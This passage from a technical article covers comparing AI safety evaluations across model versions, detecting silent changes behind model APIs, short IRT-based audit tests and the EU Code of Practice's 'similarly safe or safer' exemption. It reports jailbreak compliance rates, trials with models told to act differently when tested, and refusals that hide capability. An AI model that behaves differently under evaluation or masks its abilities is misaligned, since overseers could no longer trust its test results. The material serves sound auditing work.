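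Readers therefore can't combine Google's comparisons to track safety across several versions. Text violations rose by 8.7 points between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash and fell by 3.9 points between Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash, but the two figures come from different versions of the test, so readers can't tell from the cards whether Gemini 3.5 Flash is safer on text prompts than Gemini 2.0 Flash was. Google could answer this by also running one much older model on each revised test. In the 2026 card, Google also replaced instruction following, the measure it had used to explain the rise in violations, with unjustified refusals.

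OpenAI also reports different tests in different documents. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, has sections on static jailbreaks, which use fixed prompts, and on harmful requests in agent work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update to two other models five weeks later, has neither section but adds a mental health benchmark. Both cards include tests of jailbreaks over several turns.

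Tests with several turns are more realistic, but they make versions harder to compare. A simulated user's next message depends on the model's last response, so even in an unchanged test, two versions can start from the same opening message and face quite different conversations by the fifth turn. A cautious version may also draw more persistent attacks than one that gives in at once. Fixed prompts do not have this problem, which is a reason to keep some even after they become easy.

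The way developers choose test items can also favour the new version. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has a section on hallucinations in cases that users flagged. Such cases are valuable because they come from real use. But suppose two equally good versions each fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A test made up of the old version's failures would show a failure rate of 100% for the old version and 5% for the new one. It would also miss nearly all the prompts on which only the new version fails, which are the ones a regression test is meant to find. Evaluators can avoid this bias by collecting flagged cases from both versions, but only once some people have used the new one.

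The right answer to the same test item can change between versions when the developer changes its policy. Anthropic designed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 to block the same risky cybersecurity exchanges as those of Fable 5, except that Fable 5.1 allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities. In a hypothetical test of 100 cybersecurity requests, 20 ask for such a search. Fable 5 refuses all 100, and Fable 5.1 refuses all but those 20. Under the old policy, Fable 5 scores 100% and Fable 5.1 scores 80%, so the new version seems to have got worse. Under the new policy, Fable 5.1 is right every time and Fable 5 is too strict on 20 requests. An evaluator should report the results for those 20 separately and attribute the change to the developer's decision, though people can still disagree about whether that decision was wise.

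### Thresholds and borrowed results

Much of the material in recent documents is meant to establish whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, not to compare it with earlier versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its evaluations of biological capabilities by whether they help to establish a "High" or a "Critical" level of risk, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses critical capability levels in a similar way. A new version can pass these assessments even if it is much closer to the threshold than the old version was.

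Developers also rely on results from other models. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach any critical capability level, mainly because Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached one and the new model showed no meaningful new dangerous capabilities. It ran additional cybersecurity tests because earlier models in the series had reached an alert threshold in that field. Relying on another model's results is sensible for capabilities, because if a stronger model can't carry out a dangerous task, a weaker one probably can't either.

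Showing that a new model is no more capable than an old one does not show that it refuses harmful requests as reliably, because a less capable model may well be more willing to help with them. The comparison is not straightforward evidence of alignment either. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. But it also reports finding no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5 itself. That direct evidence is necessary because two models with the same skills can have had different safety training.

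Few readers are likely to find a small regression in documents this long. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed commentary on OpenAI's card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he tried to skip the parts that look as expected. Google helps readers by marking improvements and regressions in different colours. A developer could also open each card with a list of every category that got worse, with the old and new rates, the number of items and the share of failures that reviewers confirmed.

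## Detecting an unannounced change behind an API

Model cards and system cards compare versions that a developer has announced, but many companies use a model through an API, and the provider can change what runs behind it without telling anyone. A company that tested a model in March may be using a different version in May under the same name.

### How one name comes to cover several versions

Sometimes the provider replaces the weights. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct. It recorded the switch in a public changelog, which customers may not have read. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected the change from outside, and their paper *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also cites accidental changes. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure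 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Providers also save memory by compressing a model, or storing its weights with fewer bits, which can make it either more or less safe. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with copies whose weights had 4 bits instead of 16. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on these prompts, but when Kaya supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the copy continued it more often than the original did.

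Some providers compress the key-value cache, where a model stores its intermediate results for the text so far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that with a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, got only 3% worse, so a provider that monitored only perplexity would probably have missed the change.

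Serving software can change a model's behavior even if the weights stay the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared identical models on several serving programs. One model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by 16.6 percentage points and its vulnerability to jailbreaks by 8.9 percentage points. Much of the gap in mathematics came from hidden defaults, such as a penalty that one program applies to repeated words.

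A routing service adds another source of variation because it passes each request to one of several hosting companies. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, by Higton, Tucker and Barrie, shows that choosing an open model and setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem. A forum post from June 2026, *the name is not the model*, compares a Gemini model's responses to 100 harmful requests sent through the routing service OpenRouter and directly through Google. Eleven graders each judged how many responses were harmful, and their median rate was 57% through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. Over twelve days, compliance through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% while the version label stayed the same. The test covered only one model and 100 prompts, so it shows that such gaps can occur but not how common they are.

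Unofficial resellers are riskier still. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a named model) from three such resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Harmfulness scores ranged from below the official model's score to nearly double it. The researchers caution that different behaviour alone doesn't prove that a reseller has substituted another model.

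### Placing a model on the scale with forty items

Running thousands of items is impractical for an auditor checking an endpoint every week. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory (IRT) to choose a small number of useful items. Their eight benchmarks contain 5,067 usable items in total and measure more than one trait. Each model has a separate θ, or trait level, on each benchmark.

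The item information, a²P(1 − P), is the square of a signal divided by the noise. The signal, aP(1 − P), is the rate at which the chance of a safe response, P, rises with θ. The noise is the variance of the response, P(1 − P). The information is largest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail, and it is low on saturated datasets.

The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, summed over items. Forty items with a = 2 and P = 0.5 provide 1 unit of information each, for a standard error of 0.16. If the items instead have a = 1 and P = 0.93, each provides only 0.065 units, and the standard error rises to 0.62. An auditor would need more than 600 of these easier items to match the precision of the first forty.

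To choose items with P near 0.5, the auditor needs a rough idea of θ, which the test is meant to measure. Adaptive testing starts with a guess, gives the most informative item for that guess, updates the estimate and repeats. With about ten items chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on three refusal and over-refusal benchmarks with 18–34% less error than with ten random items. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the study's eight benchmarks.

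Items can also look more discriminating than they are. When the researchers split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Adding a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Without such a correction, an auditor would select items partly because chance had inflated their estimates, and would overestimate the precision of the short test.

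### Three checks and the records they need

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose three checks. All of them require a set of items, and the first two also require each item's difficulty and discrimination.

| Check | Records of the model needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response pattern improbable for this level? | none | a change limited to some items |
| Has the level moved? | an earlier estimate of θ | a general rise or fall in safety |
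| Do individual responses match stored ones? | earlier responses to the same items | different failures at the same level |

For the first check, suppose a model's θ implies a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. The chance that it passes only the easy item is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the chance that it passes only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is suspicious. A person-fit statistic extends this comparison to all the items. The researchers set the cutoff so that 10% of 171 ordinary models would fall below it, which means one ordinary model in ten triggers a false alarm.

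In trials with models instructed to behave differently when tested, this check caught most changes that affected only some benchmark items but missed most that affected all items equally. A model that changes uniformly looks like an ordinary model with a different level of the trait being measured. The check also assumes that each benchmark measures one trait, so a model that has always been strict about malware and lax about copyright could fail it without having changed.

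The second check estimates θ from 40 items and flags a change if the estimate differs from the earlier value by more than the smallest gap that 40 items can resolve at that level. To see how often this would reveal that one model had replaced another, the researchers examined all 8,911 pairs of 134 models. A 40-item test separated 99.5% of the pairs on at least one benchmark.

A change may be detectable on only one benchmark, so an auditor who doesn't know which one would need to run eight 40-item tests, or 320 items in total. Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the eight tests were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would flag an unchanged model 34% of the time.

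Most of the 8,911 pairs are also much less alike than an old version and its update. Only about 7% of pairs in the study's full list of 192 models share a developer, but 24 of the 41 pairs that the test could not tell apart were different snapshots or sizes of a model from the same developer. The check is therefore most likely to miss an update that keeps the general level of safety.

The third check compares individual responses. The 41 inseparable pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items, about 21% of the total. To test whether such differences could identify a model, the researchers collected new responses to 500 items from each of 16 endpoints and matched them with stored responses. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries that apparently served the same weights. Responses from the two entries differed on 8.0–9.4%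 of items, less than the 10.0–10.2% on which each entry's own responses changed when it was retested.

### The same level, but different failures

For regression testing, the 41 pairs matter more than the other 8,870. They show that two versions can have about the same safety level and still fail on different prompts, which is DIF with little or no impact. Suppose an old version fails on 10 of 100 prompts, and its replacement handles all of those safely but fails on 10 others. Both score 90%, and an estimate of θ may barely move, but a user whose work involves the 10 new failures is worse off.

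A paired test that compares how many prompts got better with how many got worse would also find no difference, because there were ten of each. The auditor has to check whether 20 changes is more than the same version would produce if tested twice. If it is, something has changed, but the total doesn't show whether responses became safer or less safe. The auditor still has to list the prompts that went from safe to unsafe and check whether they cluster in one language, type of harm or kind of task.

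When Xu and colleagues compressed the cache of the model Yi-9B to 2 bits, it refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, but complied with 54.9% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. These changes would partly cancel out in an overall refusal rate.

### Ordinary variation comes first

A changed result on a single prompt may not mean much. Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. The safety label still changed on 3–10% of prompts, depending on the model, while the overall rate moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Many responses were so close to the boundary between complying and refusing that a tiny disturbance could change the label, so Kaya doesn't treat a changed label as evidence of harm. The result for 4-bit Llama is convincing because 54 prompts moved from compliance to refusal and only 13 moved the other way,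 while the 8-bit copy showed no clear shift.

Sampling has the same effect. In the forum post's first two runs through OpenRouter, the compliance rate was 57% both times, but 36 of the 100 decisions changed, 18 in each direction. There was no sign of a lasting change in the model.

The amount of ordinary variation depends heavily on the grader. Even at temperature zero, the endpoints that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested received different grades on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. The TruthfulQA grader measures how similar a response is to reference answers and applies a cutoff, so a small change in wording can reverse the grade. The researchers collected responses through OpenRouter and name provider routing as another cause of variation.

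If the other seven benchmarks were all as stable as Do-Not-Answer, two runs of the same model would differ on roughly 320 of the 5,067 items. The inseparable pairs of models differed on far more, a median of 1,052. But the two most similar models differed on only 284, so the full set of items may not distinguish them from repeated runs of one model.

In the same study, one endpoint appeared to drift, disagreeing with its own responses from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. This would look unremarkable against the 25% median, but repeated tests of that endpoint had differed on only 2.0% of items. An auditor therefore needs a separate baseline for each endpoint, using the same items and grader. If a routing service is involved, the auditor should spread the repeated tests over several hours or days, because a quick repeat may reach the same host and understate normal variation.

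### Comparing outputs without grading them

Other methods ask only whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several responses to each prompt from a trusted reference and from the API. They count the positions at which two responses have the same token or character, and combine the averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

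MMD = agreement within the reference + agreement within the API − 2 × agreement between them.

If two responses from the same source match in 30 positions on average, but responses from different sources match in only 22, the distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. The distance should be close to zero if both sources serve the same model. The auditor can find out how large a distance chance could produce by shuffling the responses between the two sources many times and recalculating the distance each time.

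In simulations with an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compression. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test can also compare an API's current responses with its earlier ones, which makes it suitable for closed models.

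This test needs no grader, so grading errors can't affect it. But it detects any change in the text, including changes unrelated to safety. Even for coding ability, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Comparing graded responses is closer to what a safety auditor wants to know, but the grader adds noise.

Later work has made monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues use "border inputs", short prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. Like items with P near 0.5, these prompts are sensitive because a tiny change in the model can change the result. The researchers find them by sending random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then repeat five of these prompts regularly. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices,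 around a thirtieth of the cost of an MMD test with similar accuracy. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they found lasting changes at eight, including the switch at Together AI. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that simple statistics can detect even a single step of further training when an API also returns token probabilities.

Such sensitive tests are useful for deciding when to run a proper safety test, but they can't replace one. Kaya's 8-bit copies gave different text for most prompts without a clear shift in safety, so many of the changes these tests detect will be harmless.

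*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, argues that a test calibrated on one standard set-up may wrongly flag honest providers, because they choose different temperatures, word penalties and system prompts. When the company calibrated an adapted MMD test on 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups, the test never detected an endpoint that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. API-TAIL's method adjusts for differences that affect all the responses, then counts the responses that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints.

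However, the method requires the weights of the claimed model, which rules out most closed models. It also failed completely in one comparison where the substitute was the model's previous release. More importantly, a test for fraud can ignore legitimate changes, such as a new system prompt or word penalty, but a test for regressions can't, because these changes may still make a model less safe. A customer looking for regressions should therefore compare the endpoint with its own past behaviour rather than with every set-up an honest provider might use.

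Agents may need a separate check, because their text can look normal while their actions change. *AgentProv* (2026) applies an MMD test to the tools that a model calls. The test detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs tested.

### How long a short test stays useful

The items that best separate today's models may give an auditor little information about later ones. An item with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0 provides 1 unit of information about a model at θ = 0 but only 0.07 about a model at θ = 2, which passes it 98% of the time. With forty such items, the standard error of θ is 0.16 for the first model and 0.59 for the second. An auditor may therefore miss a moderate decline in a much safer model, even though the same items worked well on its predecessor.

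Adaptive testing can move on to harder items only if the collection contains enough of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models and new settings will need their own calibration. To keep new results comparable with old ones, an auditor can add items gradually and give old and new items to the same models. The old items then serve as anchors, if they still work the same way.

Their short tests also reproduce scores only on the eight benchmarks they came from, which consist of text prompts. A new version could pass all three checks and still be less safe when it uses tools. Stored responses can help detect this kind of regression only if some come from agent tasks.

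## The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer doesn't have to let outside experts test a new model before release if the developer shows that it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The rule is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which came out in July 2025.

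The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm from the models' advanced capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological attack. The Code describes one way to meet this requirement and binds only companies that choose to sign it. Other companies must comply with the Act by other means, and signing doesn't prove that a company complies. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant to only a few companies. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for these models.

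### What a developer can skip

Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories describe the results to the AI Office in a Model Report.

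A model that is similarly safe or safer still needs its own assessment, and the developer must explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies. The main requirement the developer can skip is outside scrutiny.

| What the developer can skip | When |
|---|---|
| Tests by independent evaluators before release | for each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | for each risk on which the model qualifies |
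| An updated Model Report every six months, otherwise due for its most capable models | if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| A public summary of the Model Report | if the model qualifies (the Code doesn't say on how many risks) |

### The conditions

The earlier model has to be a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. It must either have been on the market before the Code came out, in which case it need not have been assessed under the Code, or have passed a full assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and the Code treats this as met if the developer built the model. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

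The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

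Samwald and colleagues do not name any benchmarks or set a minimum number. The benchmarks must be "light-weight" but also at least state of the art, and they must meet the Code's general standards for evaluations. Because a lower score counts as safer, the comparison makes sense only for tests of dangerous capabilities or counts of harmful responses. On a refusal benchmark, where a higher score is better, the rule read literally would count the less safe model as safer.

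### How small a margin is negligible

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but the rule can hardly work without a margin. If two models are equally capable, the new one will come out ahead on about half the benchmarks by chance. With ten independent benchmarks, the new model would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts if there were no margin, compared with 79% of the time with a margin of two standard errors.

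On a short benchmark, however, two standard errors is a wide margin. If both models solve half of 200 tasks, and their results on each task are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The margin would then be 10 points, which is hard to call negligible. Reducing it to 2 points would take 5,000 tasks, or 2,000 if the models' results differed on only a fifth of them.

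The Code also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement error and missing information. The margin of error lets a slightly higher score pass, but the safety margin requires more caution when the scores are uncertain. Equal scores on the 200 tasks are still compatible with a true increase of about 8 points, so a cautious developer would need more evidence before calling the models equivalent. The next section explains non-inferiority testing, a method for claims of this kind.

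Small increases can also add up. The Code seems to allow a model that qualified under the rule to become the reference for the next one, as long as it completed its own assessment. If each of five successive models scores 1 point higher than its predecessor, the last scores 5 points above the original. Developers could avoid this by always comparing a new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

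### Two models with the same average

The rule depends on the benchmarks working the same way for both models. The table illustrates what can go wrong, using an invented benchmark of 200 cyberattack tasks, with 50 in each of four fields. It shows how many tasks each model solves.

| Field | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 30 | 24 |
| Cryptography | 30 | 23 |
| Reverse engineering | 30 | 23 |
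| Industrial control systems | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Both models score 50%, so the new one meets the benchmark condition. But if the developer treats each field as a separate benchmark, the new model fails, because its score on industrial control systems rose from 20% to 60%. The Code requires that *all* scores be no higher, so a developer can't average across benchmarks, but can still average within a benchmark and decide what counts as one.

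A DIF analysis that matched the models on total score would treat them as equally capable and flag the industrial tasks, on which the new model's odds of success are six times as high. That difference is the danger the assessment should find, not a flaw in the tasks, since someone who wants to attack a power station doesn't care how well the model does at cryptography.

The other two conditions may still stop this model from qualifying. A developer that looks at the results by field will know about the difference and can't ignore it, but one that looks only at the total may not know, although the Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected capabilities. Requiring developers to report scores by field would mostly solve this problem.

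The benchmark could also become uniformly harder for the new model. Suppose the reference model attempts every task and solves 50%, while the new model could solve 70% but refuses a random 30% of them. The new model scores 49% and appears slightly less capable. A jailbreak that stops the refusals would raise its score to 70%. A DIF analysis wouldn't detect such a uniform shift.

The Code's evaluation standards address this problem by requiring developers to draw out a model's full abilities, and they mention refusals as a possible cause of scores that are too low. Developers can meet these standards by testing versions without safeguards. However, the provisions on similar models don't explicitly require a developer to run both models at the same time with the same software. If some test tasks had leaked into the reference model's training data, for example, its score would be too high and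 a more capable successor could pass.

### Capability and risk

The rule's benchmark condition also assumes that a model with no greater capability poses no greater risk. This is reasonable if the two models are equally willing to cause harm. In a simple model of misuse, though,

chance of useful help = chance that the model complies × chance that its answer works.

Suppose the reference model complies with 5% of dangerous requests and half its answers work, so 2.5% of requests succeed. The new model is less capable, so only 45% of its answers work, but it complies with 20% of requests. Its success rate is 9%, more than three times as high.

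Samwald and colleagues evidently didn't think capability scores were enough, because the third condition covers behavioural tendencies and safeguards. But that condition is weaker than the one on benchmarks. A developer has to compare capability scores, whereas for safeguards it only has to know of no difference likely to raise the risk and have no other reason to expect one. The Code requires the developer to test any safeguards that its decision depends on, so its own assessment should reveal a large decline in refusals, but it doesn't have to give the reference model the same refusal test.

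Outside testing can reveal such differences. In an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found a loss of refusals that a capability benchmark would not have shown. A developer that uses the rule for biological risk can skip outside tests for that risk, and so may miss evidence that the model doesn't qualify.

The rule also covers only systemic risks. A new model could write less secure code or respond worse to users who talk about suicide and still qualify as similarly safe or safer on all four listed risks. Under the Code, developers are also supposed to consider other risks, including risks to public mental health, but the rule applies to one of these only if the developer identifies it as systemic.

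### When an update needs a new assessment

Many updates don't create a new model in the legal sense. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. But the Code treats each version separately when comparing models, so a developer can apparently use the rule for an update too.

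A signatory has to repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds in some material respect. Among the Code's examples are:

- a material change in capabilities or behavioural tendencies, for instance from further training, new tools or more computing power at run time
- a material change in how people use the model
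- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were misleading.

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the updated version. It must also reassess each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is similarly safe or safer on every risk.

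No particular score triggers a new assessment. Between full assessments, developers run quicker tests at points they choose. METR suggests, for example, testing after each further round of training, before giving the model new tools, and whenever effective computing power doubles.

The word "material" leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. A company that compresses its model to save memory must decide for itself whether the change is material. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which came before the Code, would have been a difficult case, because without a test for sycophancy OpenAI might not have recognised the change as material.

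### The case for the rule

Without an exemption, developers would have to arrange outside tests for every new model, including small ones that are weaker than models already on the market. Under the Code, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6 Astra and for its next two GPT-6 models were only five weeks apart. The Code also lets a developer go ahead without qualified evaluators if an early search finds none, which suggests that they may also be scarce. Repeated tests of nearly identical models would take up time that evaluators could spend on models with new capabilities.

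Samwald and colleagues base this on proportionality, the principle that scrutiny should match the risk. Developers don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, but they must continue to watch for new evidence through user feedback, incident reports and other monitoring. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because of a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. That is a long time if the incident revealed a fault that both models share. During those six months, the developer can continue without outside tests, though it must still act if it finds the new model's own risks unacceptable.

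The case is strongest for small updates and for smaller versions of a tested model, where the developer can compare the two versions task by task. It is weaker when the new version can do new kinds of work, because the old benchmarks may not cover that work.

### Since enforcement began

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require developers to correct problems (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk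 assessments after recent safety incidents (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Searches in early December 2026 found no developer that had publicly invoked the rule. A developer could mention it in its safety framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) serves as the public summary of such a framework. Google DeepMind made an argument of similar form in a model card when it relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but that is not the same as claiming the legal status.

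The searches also found no revised version of the Code. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from late October 2026, interprets another part of the safety chapter as it stood in 2025. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report published that month by the research organisation GovAI, treats a revised Code as a possible future step.

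Recent criticism of the wider system applies to this rule too. GovAI finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and their results are hard to compare. Martino Lena argues that developers still partly define safety by their own criteria. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check them. Under the rule on similar models, the developer chooses the reference model, the benchmarks and the margin, and then judges the result. The AI Office can challenge that judgment, but its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

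Developers may be using the rule despite the lack of public examples. They have to justify their use of it in a report to the AI Office, but the same rule can exempt them from publishing a summary of that report.

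## Designing a regression test across domains and versions

Before replacing a model with a new version, a team needs to know whether the new version is less safe in any domain that matters. Standard methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF) can't show this, because each version would be a group of only one test-taker. The test instead needs many items to show whether a change extends beyond a few prompts, and repeated runs to show whether a changed response is more than chance. The conclusions apply only to these two versions and to prompts like those in the test.

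### A general change and an uneven one

Both versions should answer the same items. A simple statistical model of their responses is

log-odds of a safe response = −bᵢ for the old version,

log-odds of a safe response = −bᵢ + δ + γ_d for the new version.

Here bᵢ is the difficulty of item i, on a scale that puts the old version's level at 0. The version effect δ is the average change over all domains, and the version-by-domain effect γ_d is how far domain d departs from that average. The γ_d sum to zero. A negative δ is a general regression, and a negative γ_d means that the new version did worse in domain d than its average change would predict. The total change in domain d is δ + γ_d, so the new version can be worse for users there even if δ is positive.

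Suppose the old version responds safely to 97% of typical items in each of ten domains. If δ is −0.2 and γ_d is −1.0 in one domain and +0.11 in the other nine, the safe rate falls to 90.7% in the first domain and 96.7% in the others. The average falls by less than one percentage point, to 96.1%.

Making the γ values sum to zero is a convention that in effect uses all the domains together as the anchor. A different convention would split the change differently between δ and γ_d but leave their sum the same, so a release decision should depend on δ + γ_d.

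### An unchanged total that hides a bad domain

A hypothetical evaluation has 1,000 items, 100 in each of ten domains. The old and new versions of a model each fail 30 items. The new version safely handles 18 of the items the old version failed, but fails 18 that the old version handled safely.

| Items | Old version fails | Fixed | New failures | New version fails | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
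| One domain (100) | 3 | 1 | 12 | 14 | 0.0034 |
| Other nine domains (900) | 27 | 17 | 6 | 16 | 0.035 |
| All (1,000) | 30 | 18 | 18 | 30 | 1.00 |

McNemar's test uses only the items whose result changed. If the two versions are equally safe, each changed item is as likely to be a fix as a new failure. In the first domain, 13 items changed and only one was a fix. Under that assumption, the chance of at most one fix in 13 changes is 14/8,192, or 0.0017, and doubling it to allow for equally extreme results in the other direction gives 0.0034.

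Under the statistical model above, if an item's result changed, the probability that the change was a fix is σ(δ + γ_d), whatever the item's difficulty. This simple test therefore checks whether δ + γ_d is zero without estimating 1,000 difficulties. The estimate of δ + γ_d is the logarithm of the ratio of fixes to new failures. It is −2.48 in the bad domain, where the new version is much less safe, and 1.04 in the other nine combined, where it is safer.

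Even if nothing had changed, at least one of the ten domains could have a p-value below 0.05 up to 40% of the time. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by ten, which raises 0.0034 to 0.034. Holm's method, which is never less sensitive, multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine and so on, and stops at the first that is no longer significant. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), a study of models that edit programs directly, uses exact McNemar tests and applies Holm's method to its 18 main tests.

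The correction makes small regressions hard to detect. With ten domains, a domain with no fixes needs at least nine new failures for its corrected p-value to fall below 0.05. The test would not flag a domain whose failures rose from 3 to 8 in 100.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided McNemar test, which checks only whether the new version is worse and so halves the p-value of an apparent decline. They also compare ways to combine several benchmarks into one decision. Pooling all the changed items works best if a decline is widespread, but in the invented evaluation it would compare 18 items that got worse with 18 that got better and detect no decline. Their "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of decline and uses simulated coin tosses to estimate how strong the strongest evidence would be by chance.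 It works best if only one benchmark got worse, so it is better for finding a single bad domain.

### Repeated runs and related items

Scores can also change when the model stays the same. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 items with the same command at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the scores changed. With different serving software or hardware, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. On 1,000 items, these rates would produce 13 to 28 changes, compared with 36 in the invented evaluation. Such changes go in both directions, so they don't bias McNemar's test, but they make a real decline harder to detect.

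*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) separated lasting changes from noise by running two pairs of small open models ten times on each of 2,000 exam questions. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but it did worse on 10.3% of the questions and better on 11.0%. It was better in economics, law and psychology and worse in physics. A single run at temperature zero missed 42% of the changes that the ten runs identified, and 25% of the changes it did find were noise when checked against the ten runs.

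That standard was too lenient for borderline questions. Cacioli used one margin of error for all questions, including the many that a model always got right or always got wrong, so a shift of two runs in ten counted as a reliable change. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores on it would differ by at least that much about half the time, so some of the changes that the single run "missed" were probably noise. In the other pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the number of declines was no larger than shuffling the version labels could produce.

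With ten runs per version, a fairer test would count an item as worse only if its safe responses fell from ten to about five (p = 0.03), before correcting for testing 1,000 items. Ten runs are therefore more useful for choosing which responses people should read than for proving that a particular item got worse.

To compare whole domains, the analyst can first average the runs for each item:

dᵢ = safe share of the new version's runs − safe share of the old version's runs.

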